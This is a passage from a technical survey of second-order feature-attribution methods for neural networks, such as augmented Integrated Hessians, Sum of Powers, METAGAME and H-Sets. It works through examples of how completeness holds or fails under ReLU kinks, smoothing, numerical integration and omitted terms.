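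### Augmented Integrated Hessians

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a repair that leaves the nested construction alone and changes the function it works on. Their augmented IH of order $k$ has four steps:

1. Compute the synergy functions of all sets of up to $k$ features.
2. Give each synergy in full to its own set.
3. Subtract these synergies from $f$. The remainder $r$ contains only interactions among more than $k$ features.
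4. Apply IH to $r$ and add the results to the scores from step 2.

Let $\mathrm{IH}_T(f)$ be the IH score of the set $T$, which at order 2 is $\Gamma_{ii}$ for a single feature and $2\Gamma_{ij}$ for a pair. Then

$$\mathrm{IH}^*_T(f) = \sigma_T + \mathrm{IH}_T(r), \qquad r = f - \sum_{|S|\le k}\sigma_S.$$

The sum includes the empty set, whose synergy is the constant $f(x')$. All other synergies vanish at the baseline, so $r(x') = 0$. Completeness of IH then makes the IH scores of $r$ sum to $r(x)$, and therefore

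$$\sum_{0<|T|\le k}\mathrm{IH}^*_T(f) = \sum_{0<|T|\le k}\sigma_T(x) + r(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The proof covers every function smooth enough for IH, because resetting features to their baselines and subtracting the results do not make a function less smooth. For a model with two features, $r$ is zero and the scores are the synergies.

The price is extra computation. At order 2, only one of the subtracted synergies depends on both $i$ and $j$, so the pair's score simplifies to

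$$\mathrm{IH}^*_{\{i,j\}}(f) = \sigma_{\{i,j\}} + 2\Gamma_{ij}(f) - 2\Gamma_{ij}(g),$$

where $g$ is $f$ with all features except $i$ and $j$ at their baselines. IH evaluates all its derivatives along one line. The correction needs a separate line for each pair, and a 100-by-100-pixel image has about 50 million pairs.

Interactions among more than $k$ features, where $k$ is the chosen order, still contribute to main effects. At order 2, augmented IH treats $x_1x_2x_3$ exactly as IH does, assigning $1/9$ to each single feature. The baseline test permits this because it does not restrict how a method divides such interactions.

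### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other method, Sum of Powers, never gives any part of an interaction among more than $k$ features to a set smaller than $k$. At order 2, each single feature gets its synergy. The score of a pair $\{i,j\}$ combines IG with a Shapley value:

1. Treat the IG attribution of $i$ as a function of the input.
2. Hold $i$ at its input value and let the other $n-1$ features be players. The payoff of a group is the IG attribution of $i$ when only that group and $i$ have their input values.
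3. Find the Shapley value of $j$ in this game.
4. Exchange $i$ and $j$, repeat, and add the two results.

In $x_1x_2^2$, IG gives $x_1$ a third of the term. With $x_1$ held at 1, switching on $x_2$ raises the attribution of $x_1$ from 0 to $1/3$. With $x_2$ held at 1, switching on $x_1$ raises the attribution of $x_2$ from 0 to $2/3$. These increases sum to 1, so the pair gets the whole term.

For a higher order $k$, step 3 uses the top-order scores of the Shapley–Taylor index of order $k-1$, and all sets smaller than $k$ get their synergies. The effect on a monomial $x^m$ that contains $s$ features is easy to state. If $s \le k$, the full set of features gets everything. If $s > k$, each subset $T$ of size $k$ gets

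$$\frac{1}{\binom{s-1}{k-1}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in T}m_i}{|m|}\,x^m,$$

and smaller sets get nothing.

These shares satisfy completeness if they sum to $x^m$ over all subsets of size $k$. Each feature belongs to $\binom{s-1}{k-1}$ of these subsets, so its exponent appears that many times in the sum. The exponents add up to $|m|$, both factors cancel, and the total is $x^m$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the continuity condition to extend this to analytic functions, which again requires the Taylor series to converge on the whole box of possible inputs.

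### The rules on one monomial

The monomial $x_1^2x_2x_3$ shows how the rules differ when an interaction is too large for the order. Its value at $(1,1,1)$ is 1, and its three exponents sum to 4. At order 2, the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{1,3\}$ | $\{2,3\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH and augmented IH | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
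| Taylor-remainder | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every row sums to 1. Sum of Powers keeps the main effects at zero, as Shapley–Taylor does, but gives more to the pairs that include the squared feature. At order 3, augmented IH and Sum of Powers both give the whole monomial to the triple, while IH gives the triple only $3/16$.

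A large exponent widens the gap. In $x_1^{100}x_2x_3$ at order 2, IH and augmented IH give 96% of the term to $x_1$ alone and about 2% to the pair $\{1,2\}$, while Sum of Powers gives that pair 49.5%. A search for strong pairs would find this one with Sum of Powers but could easily miss it with the other two methods, even though $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ or $x_3$ is zero.

### Turning an attribution into a game

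The game inside Sum of Powers does not depend on IG. Baniecki and colleagues generalize it to any attribution method that can run on inputs with some features masked, and call the framework METAGAME. Let $a_i(S)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ when the features in $S$ have their input values and the others have their baseline values. The players are all features except $i$, and a group $S$ earns $a_i(S\cup\{i\})$. The meta-attribution $M_{ij}$ is the Shapley value of player $j$ in this game:

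$$M_{ij} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(a_i(S\cup\{i,j\}) - a_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr).$$

The interaction measures how much feature $j$ influences the attribution of feature $i$. The main effect of $i$ is its attribution when every other feature is masked, $M_{ii} = a_i(\{i\})$.

Row completeness follows from the efficiency of the Shapley value. The players' values sum to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty group, so

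$$\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij} = a_i(N) - a_i(\{i\}) = a_i(N) - M_{ii}.$$

Moving $M_{ii}$ to the other side shows that row $i$ sums to $a_i(N)$, the original attribution of $i$. The proof assumes nothing about the attribution method, not even linearity.

Total completeness does need an assumption. All the entries together sum to $\sum_i a_i(N)$, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$ only if the first-order attributions are complete at that input. Gradient times input is a counterexample. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, both partial derivatives are 2, so the attributions are $(2,2)$. The matrices from gradient times input and from IG are

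$$M^{\text{grad}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{IG}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1/3\\ 2/3 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of the gradient matrix correctly sum to 2, but the matrix total is 4, twice the change in output. The IG matrix total is 2, which equals the change in output.

Completeness also determines whether the main effects have the right size. Suppose a complete method gives zero to features at their baselines. When only feature $i$ differs from its baseline, $i$ must get the whole change in output, so its main effect equals its synergy, $M_{ii} = \sigma_{\{i\}}$. This need not hold for gradient times input. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, it gives a main effect of 2, although the output rises by only 1.

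Baniecki and colleagues contrast their scores with the bivariate Shapley value, an earlier directional method from 2022. Each row of the bivariate Shapley matrix sums to the whole prediction instead of to an attribution, so the matrix for the running example sums to 4. The method also leaks in the opposite direction, from main effects into interactions. With two features and $f = x_1$, it assigns $x_1$ an influence of $1/2$ on $x_2$, a feature the model ignores.

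### The link to Sum of Powers

With IG as the first-order method, the METAGAME is the game from Sum of Powers. Baniecki and colleagues call the resulting scores Meta-IG and prove that

$$\mathrm{SP}_{\{i\}} = M_{ii}, \qquad \mathrm{SP}_{\{i,j\}} = M_{ij} + M_{ji},$$

where $\mathrm{SP}$ is the Sum of Powers score at order 2. Starting from the Shapley value instead of IG gives the Shapley–Taylor index in the same way. The link also provides a shorter completeness proof for Sum of Powers. Its scores sum to the entries of the Meta-IG matrix, whose rows sum to the IG attributions, which sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. No Taylor series is involved, so the proof covers functions whose series diverges at the input.

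The synergies show what the entries of the Meta-IG matrix mean. In the game for feature $i$, an interaction of a set $S$ contributes nothing until all the other members of $S$ are present. It then adds $i$'s IG share of that interaction, which the Shapley value divides equally among the other members. Hence

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{S\ni i,j}\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(\sigma_S)}{|S|-1}.$$

The directions therefore need to be read cautiously. In the running example, $M_{12} = 1/3$ and $M_{21} = 2/3$ are the IG shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in their common interaction. They differ because $x_2$ has the larger exponent, so the difference does not show that $x_1$ influences $x_2$ more than the reverse.

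The partners' exponents, by contrast, make no difference to how Meta-IG divides an attribution. In $x_1^2x_2x_3$, the attribution of $x_2$ is $1/4$, and Meta-IG divides it equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$. IH gives $1/8$ to $x_1$ and $1/16$ each to $x_2$ and $x_3$, so it reflects the square. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn criticize the Shapley value for ignoring exponents, but their own method has part of the same limitation. They leave open whether a different weighting, such as one using a softmax, would be better.

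### Three demands that conflict

For the running example $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, no symmetric second-order matrix can have both main effects free of interactions (the single-feature synergies) and rows that sum to the IG attributions. Its shared off-diagonal value would have to equal both $1/3$ and $2/3$.

Each method gives up one of the demands. Where a method reports one score per pair, the table puts half of it in each row:

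| Method | Main effects | Off-diagonal, row 1 | Off-diagonal, row 2 | Row sums | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | 10/9, 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/3, 2/3 | Uncontaminated main effects |
| Taylor-remainder | 1, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3, 2/3 | Uncontaminated main effects |
| Meta-IG | 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3, 2/3 | Symmetry |
| Augmented IH, Sum of Powers, Shapley–Taylor | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2, 1/2 | Rows that sum to IG |

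All four matrices sum to 2, so total completeness can't be used to choose between them. Meta-IG is the natural option for breaking down an IG attribution already in use. One number per pair is enough to list which pairs interact and how strongly, so the rows don't need to sum to the IG attributions for that purpose.

The conflict disappears if IG divides the interaction equally, as in the XOR polynomial, where each off-diagonal Meta-IG entry is $-1$. The conflict also depends on the null feature axiom. If the model had a third input that it ignored, off-diagonal entries of $1/2$ for $\{1,2\}$, $-1/6$ for $\{1,3\}$ and $1/6$ for $\{2,3\}$ would meet all three requirements, but the last two would violate the axiom by assigning interactions to the ignored input.

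### A transformer that adds integers

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate leakage with a transformer small enough to check by hand. It has one layer, one attention head and 760 parameters, and its inputs are expressions of the form $a + b$ or $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers between −9 and 9. Its error was close to zero even on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. It was also trained with a mask token, so when part of the expression is hidden, it predicts the average result over the possible tokens.

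The masking makes the correct main effects predictable. If plus and minus are equally common, the average of $a+b$ and $a-b$ is $a$, so $b$ has no effect while the sign is masked, and the sign has no effect while $b$ is masked. When the expression subtracts −5, the increase of 5 is a pure interaction between the minus sign and the number.

IH found this interaction but also gave the minus sign a main effect, which Baniecki and colleagues identify as leakage. Meta-attributions built on the Shapley value gave −5 only a small main effect and assigned most of its attribution to the interaction with the minus sign.

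They also decomposed AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backward through a transformer's layers. AttnLRP gave the minus sign and −5 attributions of opposite sign. In the meta-attributions, the minus sign added 5.38 to the attribution of −5, while −5 contributed −1.95 to the minus sign's attribution of −4.94. By row completeness, the remaining −2.99 must come from the minus sign alone and from its interaction with the first number. These results come from a few selected inputs to one tiny model, so they illustrate the theory but do not measure how much leakage matters in larger networks.

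### Interaction recognition on CLIP and MetaCLIP-2

The larger test used CLIP and a newer model of the same kind, MetaCLIP-2. Baniecki and colleagues arranged four photographs in a grid (for example, a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop) and named one to four of the objects in the caption. They used ten grids of object classes and 50 images per class. The recognition score is the share of the explanation that connects each word with the correct photograph. Random explanations score 0.25.

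None of the first-order scores in this test came from IG. The method labeled "Attention" combines attention weights with their gradients, MaskCLIP compares the embedding of each image patch with that of the caption, and Grad-ECLIP weights patch features by gradients. In the METAGAME, the caption's words were the players, and the payoff was the attribution of an image patch. The results were:

| Model | First-order method | 1 object | 1 object, with METAGAME | 4 objects | 4 objects, with METAGAME |
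|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Attention | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | MaskCLIP | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | Attention | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The jump from 0.25 at four objects overstates the improvement. A first-order method produces one map that every word in the caption shares. If that map has no negative values, its shares in the four photographs sum to 1, so they average 0.25 however good the map is. The columns for one object are a fairer comparison, and the gains there range from 0.01 to 0.56.

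Comparisons with other second-order methods are closer. Baniecki and colleagues included the integrated Jacobians that Moeller and colleagues applied to CLIP. With four objects, integrated Jacobians scored 0.86 on both models. On MetaCLIP-2, this equals the best METAGAME result, and they beat the Grad-ECLIP version for every number of objects. But they took much longer to compute and scored below 0.5 on two versions of SigLIP-2, another image–text model, where the METAGAME scores were between 0.80 and 0.91.

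These results support using a game to extract interactions from existing attribution methods, but they do not test Meta-IG or total completeness. The recognition score, like the ranking tests of IH, does not depend on the scale of the scores. It also covers only pairs of words and patches, so it cannot show whether interactions leak into main effects.

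## When the sum fails: ReLU networks, numerical error and omitted terms

The completeness proofs apply to exact integrals of functions that are smooth enough. IG needs only a Lipschitz function that is differentiable at almost every point of the path, but scores of order $k$, such as Integrated Hessians (IH) at $k=2$, need continuous derivatives up to order $k$. In practice, people differentiate networks with kinks, replace the integrals with finite sums, and sometimes drop terms that the proofs rely on, and any of these can make the scores add up to the wrong total.

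### A kink that second derivatives miss

Take $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$. The output is zero on the first half of the path, then rises to 1. Both partial derivatives are 0 before the halfway point and 1 after it, so IG gives each feature $1/2$, and completeness holds.

The second derivatives of $f$ are zero everywhere except at the kink, where they do not exist. If we ignore that one point, the IH formulas give interactions of zero. Only the first-derivative terms on the diagonal remain:

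$$\Gamma_{11} = \Gamma_{22} = \int_{1/2}^1 (-\ln u)\,du = \frac{1-\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.153.$$

The matrix sums to $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.307$, although the output rises by 1. The missing $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ is the jump in the output's slope along the path at the kink, from 0 to 2, multiplied by the weight on second derivatives there, $-u\ln u = \tfrac12\ln 2$.

Applying IG twice without the formulas gives the right total here. When $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, the IG attribution of $x_1$ is

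$$\mathrm{IG}_1(x) = x_1\left(1 - \frac{1}{x_1+x_2}\right).$$

This function does depend on $x_2$, because a larger $x_2$ makes the path reach the kink earlier. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ at $(t,t)$ is $1/(4t)$, and integrating from $1/2$ to 1 gives an interaction of $\tfrac14\ln 2 \approx 0.173$. The full matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.327 & 0.173\\ 0.173 & 0.327\end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows sum to the IG attributions. The error in the first calculation therefore comes from moving the derivative inside the integral, which the derivation of the IH formulas permits only for smooth functions. Automatic differentiation makes the same mistake, since it assigns ReLU a second derivative of zero. For a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, it reports no interactions at all.

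Even IG is undefined for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, because the whole path lies on the kink. Software still returns numbers because, by convention, it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The attributions then depend on how the programmer writes the function: $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives $(0,1)$, while $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ gives $(1,0)$. Both pairs sum to 1, so a completeness check would accept either.

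### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Janizek and colleagues avoid the kinks by swapping every ReLU in the trained network for

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr),$$

without retraining. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this function comes to ReLU. Its second derivative is a bump around $z = 0$ with height $\beta/4$ and total area 1, which supplies the term that ReLU's second derivative lacks. In the first example, the smoothed output rises by exactly 1 for every $\beta$, and as $\beta$ grows, the IH scores approach the matrix above.

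Completeness now holds for the smoothed network, not the original. SoftPlus exceeds ReLU by up to $(\ln 2)/\beta$, with the largest difference at the kink. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at $(1/2,1/2)$ with a zero baseline, the kink is at the baseline. The original output rises by 1, but with $\beta = 10$ the scores sum to the smoothed output's rise of 0.931. In a deep network, later layers can amplify or cancel such differences. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that the replacement changes outputs and first-order attributions very little. For a given input, evaluating both networks at the input and the baseline shows how much the replacement changes the total.

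Interactions are less stable than outputs. The smoothed version of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has IG attributions of $1/2$ each at $(1,1)$ for every $\beta$, but its IH matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{16} & -\tfrac{\beta}{16}\\[2pt] -\tfrac{\beta}{16} & \tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{16}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are $-0.625$ with $\beta = 10$ and $-62.5$ with $\beta = 1000$. Total and row completeness hold exactly in both cases, but the interaction depends almost entirely on the user's choice of $\beta$.

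A similar qualification applies to first-order work that relies on smoothing. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends a theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing them, and states the result for the smoothed network. One constant in the theorem can grow without limit as the smoothing shrinks. Many recent image models avoid this problem because they use GELU or SiLU activations, which are already smooth.

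### How smoothing affects the number of points

A large $\beta$ also makes the integrals harder to compute. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the matrix should sum to 1. With $\beta = 1000$ and the single-integral form of IH approximated at 100 evenly spaced points, it sums to 0.31 if each point is in the middle of its step, because no point lands on the narrow bump. It sums to 3.77 if each point is at the right-hand end of its step, because one lands exactly on top of the bump. With $\beta = 10$, the bump is wide enough for 100 points to give 1.000.

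This effect explains the factor $\beta^2$ in the one-layer bound of Janizek and colleagues, which limits $k$, the number of points per integral, to a multiple of $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in a single interaction. The corresponding bound for IG is $d\beta/\varepsilon$. Both bounds treat the size of the weights and the path length as fixed. Bounding the error of the whole matrix adds another factor of $d^2$, because the errors of all its entries can add up.

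The published proof has gaps, but the bound still holds. Janizek and colleagues assume a neuron without a bias term and an all-zeros baseline, so the path starts at the kink and only moves away from it. The $-1$ in the example above violates this assumption. The preprint's proof also omits the factor $st$ from the integrand, and its printed error bound does not shrink as $k$ grows. A simpler argument avoids these problems. For $\beta \geq 1$, the integrand can't change faster than a multiple of $d\beta^2$, whatever the bias or baseline, so the error on a $k$-by-$k$ grid ($k^2$ points) is at most a multiple of $d\beta^2/k$.

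To see whether deeper networks behave the same way, Janizek and colleagues randomly initialized two networks, with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units, and explained 10 random inputs with 100 features each. In both networks, the sum of the scores converged with fewer points when $\beta$ was smaller, and the effect of $\beta$ was stronger in the deeper network. Across their experiments, fewer than 300 points were enough for approximate completeness, and around 50 were often enough.

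### Methods that need only first derivatives

Sum of Powers and Meta-IG avoid second derivatives altogether, because they compare IG attributions on masked inputs instead of differentiating them. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0 while $x_2$ is at its baseline and $1/2$ when $x_2$ is at its input value, so the Meta-IG matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2\\ 1/2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

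It sums to 1 without any smoothing. The original network supplies all the numbers, so the total refers to the original output.

These methods still require IG to be defined along a separate path for every masked input. For $\max(x_1+x_3,\,x_2)$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG is defined because $x_1+x_3$ is larger than $x_2$ everywhere on the path after the baseline. But when we reset $x_3$ to zero, the path runs along the kink where $x_1 = x_2$, and the attributions needed for the interactions are undefined.

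### The completeness gap as a check

Even for a smooth network, software replaces the integral with a finite sum. The usual check is the completeness gap, the absolute difference between the sum of the computed scores and $f(x) - f(x')$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for IG, this gap equals the numerical error in the single integral of $h'(t)$, the slope of the output along the path. This holds because the features' finite sums add up to the finite sum for $h'$.

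The gap therefore tests the total and can be zero when every score is wrong. Take

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2^2$$

at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Along the path, the two partial derivatives are $1+t^2$ and $1-t^2$, which always add up to 2. The exact attributions are $(4/3, 2/3)$. A sloppy calculation that evaluates the gradient only once, at the input, gives $(2,0)$. The gap is zero in both cases, and it stays zero for any number of points.

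IH allows a finer check because each row of its matrix should sum to the IG attribution of the corresponding feature, which gives $n$ tests instead of one. But errors within a row can still cancel, and the smoothed maximum passes all $n$ tests for any $\beta$.

Increasing the number of points also helps identify the cause of a gap. Numerical error shrinks toward zero, but the gap of 0.693 in the ReLU example remains however many points we use. The weighted integrals in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* usually leave a similar residual. A gap that levels off above zero is a sign that the formula lacks a term or that the model violates the formula's assumptions.

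Several recent IG studies report the gap together with a separate test of the individual scores:

- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a change in output among paths through a network. In a test on 1,012 images, the gap was below 1% of the output change with only 8 points. To test single contributions, which have no exact formula, the study used their values at 512 points as a reference. At 64 points, the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.
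- *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) explains predictions about porous crystals. For one predictor, 96.4% of the crystals had a gap within 5% at 256 points, and 99.2% did at 512. The study counted a score as stable only if it changed by no more than about 5% when the number of points increased.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, recovered 99.42% of a predicted temperature shift with four points in one case. Completeness at four points still varied considerably between cases, so the paper recommends eight. It also compares maps and feature rankings computed with $m$ and $2m$ points.

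Comparing results at two resolutions would have revealed the error in the polynomial above. Increasing the number of points from one to two changes the attributions from $(2,0)$ to about $(1.63, 0.38)$, while the gap remains zero.

A relative gap is unreliable when the output barely changes. For the XOR polynomial at $(1,1)$, the change is zero, so the ratio is undefined. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the total of the gaps over many inputs by the total of the output changes. Its method bends the IG path to follow known causal relationships among features, which requires an additional numerical derivative. With 100 points on simulated data, the method's relative gap was between 0.14% and 0.20%, and it roughly halved whenever the number of points doubled. Ordinary IG had a gap of less than one part in ten million because the model was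 linear, so its gradient was the same at every point and only rounding error was left. That small gap is not evidence that IG integrates accurately in general. The paper also states that the scores were never rescaled. Multiplying them all by a constant to force the right total would close the gap without correcting how that total is divided among the features.

### Averaging over baselines

When scores are averaged over several baselines, as in Expected Hessians, completeness requires them to sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output at the baselines. That average generally differs from the output at the average baseline. For example, take $f(x)=x_1x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The IG attributions are $(2,2)$ for the first baseline and $(1.5,1.5)$ for the second, so their averages sum to 3.5. This matches the output of 4 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. The output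 at the average baseline, $(0.5,0.5)$, is 0.25, and using it instead would give a target of 3.75 and a false gap of 0.25.

The average IH matrix in this example has 1.125 on the diagonal and 0.625 off it, which again sums to 3.5.

Random sampling adds another source of error. Expected gradients, the first-order version of this idea, samples a baseline and a point on its path together, often with only one point per baseline. The computed scores therefore sum to the target only on average, and the gap between their sum and the target includes sampling error as well as any error in the target itself.

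Integrating fully from each baseline takes more computation, and some baselines need more points than others. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining uncertainty in language models, uses 128 baselines, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This requires 73,216 gradient evaluations, whereas using 2,048 points for every baseline would require 262,144. Nobody ran the larger calculation, so its accuracy is unknown.

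### The Hessian at the input

Some second-order scores have the wrong sum because they were never designed to include all the necessary terms. The simplest uses the Hessian at the input alone and scores each pair $\Delta_i\Delta_j f_{ij}(x)$, where $\Delta$ is again the change from baseline to input. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the totals are:

| Function | Change in output | Sum of Hessian scores |
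|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + 5x_2$ | 8 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ | 2 | 6 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | 0 | −4 |

A Taylor expansion around the input shows what is missing. If $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most two,

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i\Delta_i f_i(x) - \frac12\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i\Delta_j f_{ij}(x).$$

The Hessian scores therefore need a first-order term and a factor of $-\tfrac12$. For $x_1x_2$ this gives $2 - 1 = 1$, the correct value. For other functions the formula also needs higher derivatives or an integral along the path.

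### HETA for language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also evaluate the Hessian only at the input. HETA explains which tokens (words or pieces of words) led a language model to predict a particular next token. Each token $i$ gets one score,

$$A_i = M_i\,(b\,S_i + c\,K_i).$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flowing to the prediction, weighted by the size of the information the token carries. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability, and $K_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. $M_i$, $S_i$ and $K_i$ are all nonnegative. The user chooses the weights $b$ and $c$, which are both 0.5 by default.

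The formula does not support Pramanik and colleagues' statement that, when interactions between tokens are small, the scores approximately sum to the change in log-probability between the full context and a fully masked one. Doubling $b$ and $c$ doubles every score but leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. The shares $M_i$ sum to 1 over all tokens, so the total is a weighted average of the tokens' effects, whereas completeness requires their sum. The scores also can't be negative, but the change in log-probability is negative when the context makes the predicted token less likely.

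The second-order estimator in the main text also omits mixed derivatives between different tokens, which measure how those tokens interact. The appendix defines $S_i$ using all second derivatives that involve token $i$, but the estimator uses only the token's own block of the Hessian.

Pramanik and colleagues motivate the Hessian with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, for which IG gives zero between $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. The output is 0 along the whole path, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to zero. The Hessian at $(0,0)$ is also zero, so the second-order term would not help in this example.

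HETA nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. One test, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how the output distribution shifts. With GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word dependencies, HETA scored 10.3, and the best of nine competitors scored 2.05. In a second test, each passage combined an irrelevant story with a science text containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story, so it cannot exceed 1 if attributions are nonnegative. The paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, which must be on a different, unexplained scale.

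### Integrated Directional Gradients and H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, CVPR 2026) scores groups of pixels with a version of Integrated Directional Gradients, a method originally developed for text. To form the groups, it first searches for pixels with a large mixed second derivative at the input, then merges them into groups of up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels. A segmentation model keeps each group within one region of the image.

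To score a group $I$, the method draws random subsets $T$ of it. For each subset, it takes the vector of changes $\Delta$, sets the entries outside $T$ to zero, and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction $\hat a_T$. The score of the group is

$$a(I) = \sum_T\int_0^1\bigl|\nabla f(x'+t\Delta)\cdot\hat a_T\bigr|\,dt,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the vector of first derivatives. Mehrotra and colleagues claim that the group scores satisfy "approximate completeness", meaning that they sum to at most $f(x)-f(x')$, with equality when the subsets cover the whole change in the input. In the supplement to *H-Sets*, they argue that the selected groups capture only part of the total and so cannot exceed it.

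That argument would need every omitted contribution to be nonnegative. Take

$$f = x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$$

at $(1,1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The two terms cancel, so the output does not change. The search keeps only pairs whose second derivative is above a positive threshold, 0.5 in the experiments. It therefore finds $\{1,2\}$, whose second derivative is 1, and misses $\{3,4\}$, whose second derivative is $-1$. Even an exact, signed score for the first pair would be 1, which is more than the total of 0.

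The actual formula overshoots by even more. If we count each non-empty subset of $\{1,2\}$ once, the two single features contribute $1/2$ each and the pair contributes $1/\sqrt2$, for a total of 1.71. The score is also 1.71 for $f = x_1x_2$ alone. In that case the group covers the whole change in the input and the output rises by 1, so the claimed equality fails too.

Three features of the formula cause this:

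- The absolute value prevents positive and negative contributions from canceling, and it makes the bound impossible whenever the output falls.
- The sum counts the same feature again in every subset that contains it, and it grows with the number of subsets drawn.
- Scaling each direction to length 1 removes the distance between baseline and input. For $f = 3x$ with a zero baseline, the score is 3 whether $x$ is 1 or 2, while the output rises by 3 or 6.

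The absolute value also rules out linearity, another axiom that the paper claims, since $f$ and $-f$ get the same scores.

A separate problem affects the search for groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus gave noisy interactions, so they replaced ReLU with another formula. As printed, that formula approximates the slope of ReLU and drops from 1 to 0 at the kink. If the software uses it as the slope, the second derivatives across a kink integrate to 2, twice the true change in slope. This can alter which groups the search finds, but the group scores use only first derivatives.

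The experiments tested H-Sets on four image classifiers and two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. The main test removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how quickly the classifier's performance declines. In the paper's main comparison, H-Sets had the best result for all eight combinations of classifier and dataset, usually by a small margin. With the VGG network on ImageNet, for example, it scored 0.34 and the next-best method scored 0.32. In the supplement, an older method, DeepLIFT, did better than H-Sets with two of the ImageNet classifiers, scoring 0.43 with VGG. H-Sets took between 16 and 46 seconds per image on average, while IG took less than 0.3 seconds. Like the ranking tests of IH, the removal test does not depend on what the scores sum to.

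## What completeness does and does not guarantee

Rankings like those used to test Integrated Hessians (IH) cannot show whether completeness matters, so the argument for completeness depends on uses where the size of a score is important.

### What a fixed total adds

Complete scores have the same unit as the model's output. If the output is an insurance premium in dollars, a pair with a score of 40 accounts for 40 dollars of the difference from the baseline. Readers can also use the total to calculate the sum of the scores missing from a partial list. If the premium is 100 dollars above the baseline and the listed scores add up to 70, the rest must add up to 30, although they may include large positive and negative scores that offset each other.

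Completeness also prevents the double counting that occurs in the Shapley interaction index. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyzes an interaction among three features. At order 3, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index gives the triple the whole three-way synergy, but it also gives each pair half of that synergy, which is $1/4$ or $-1/4$.

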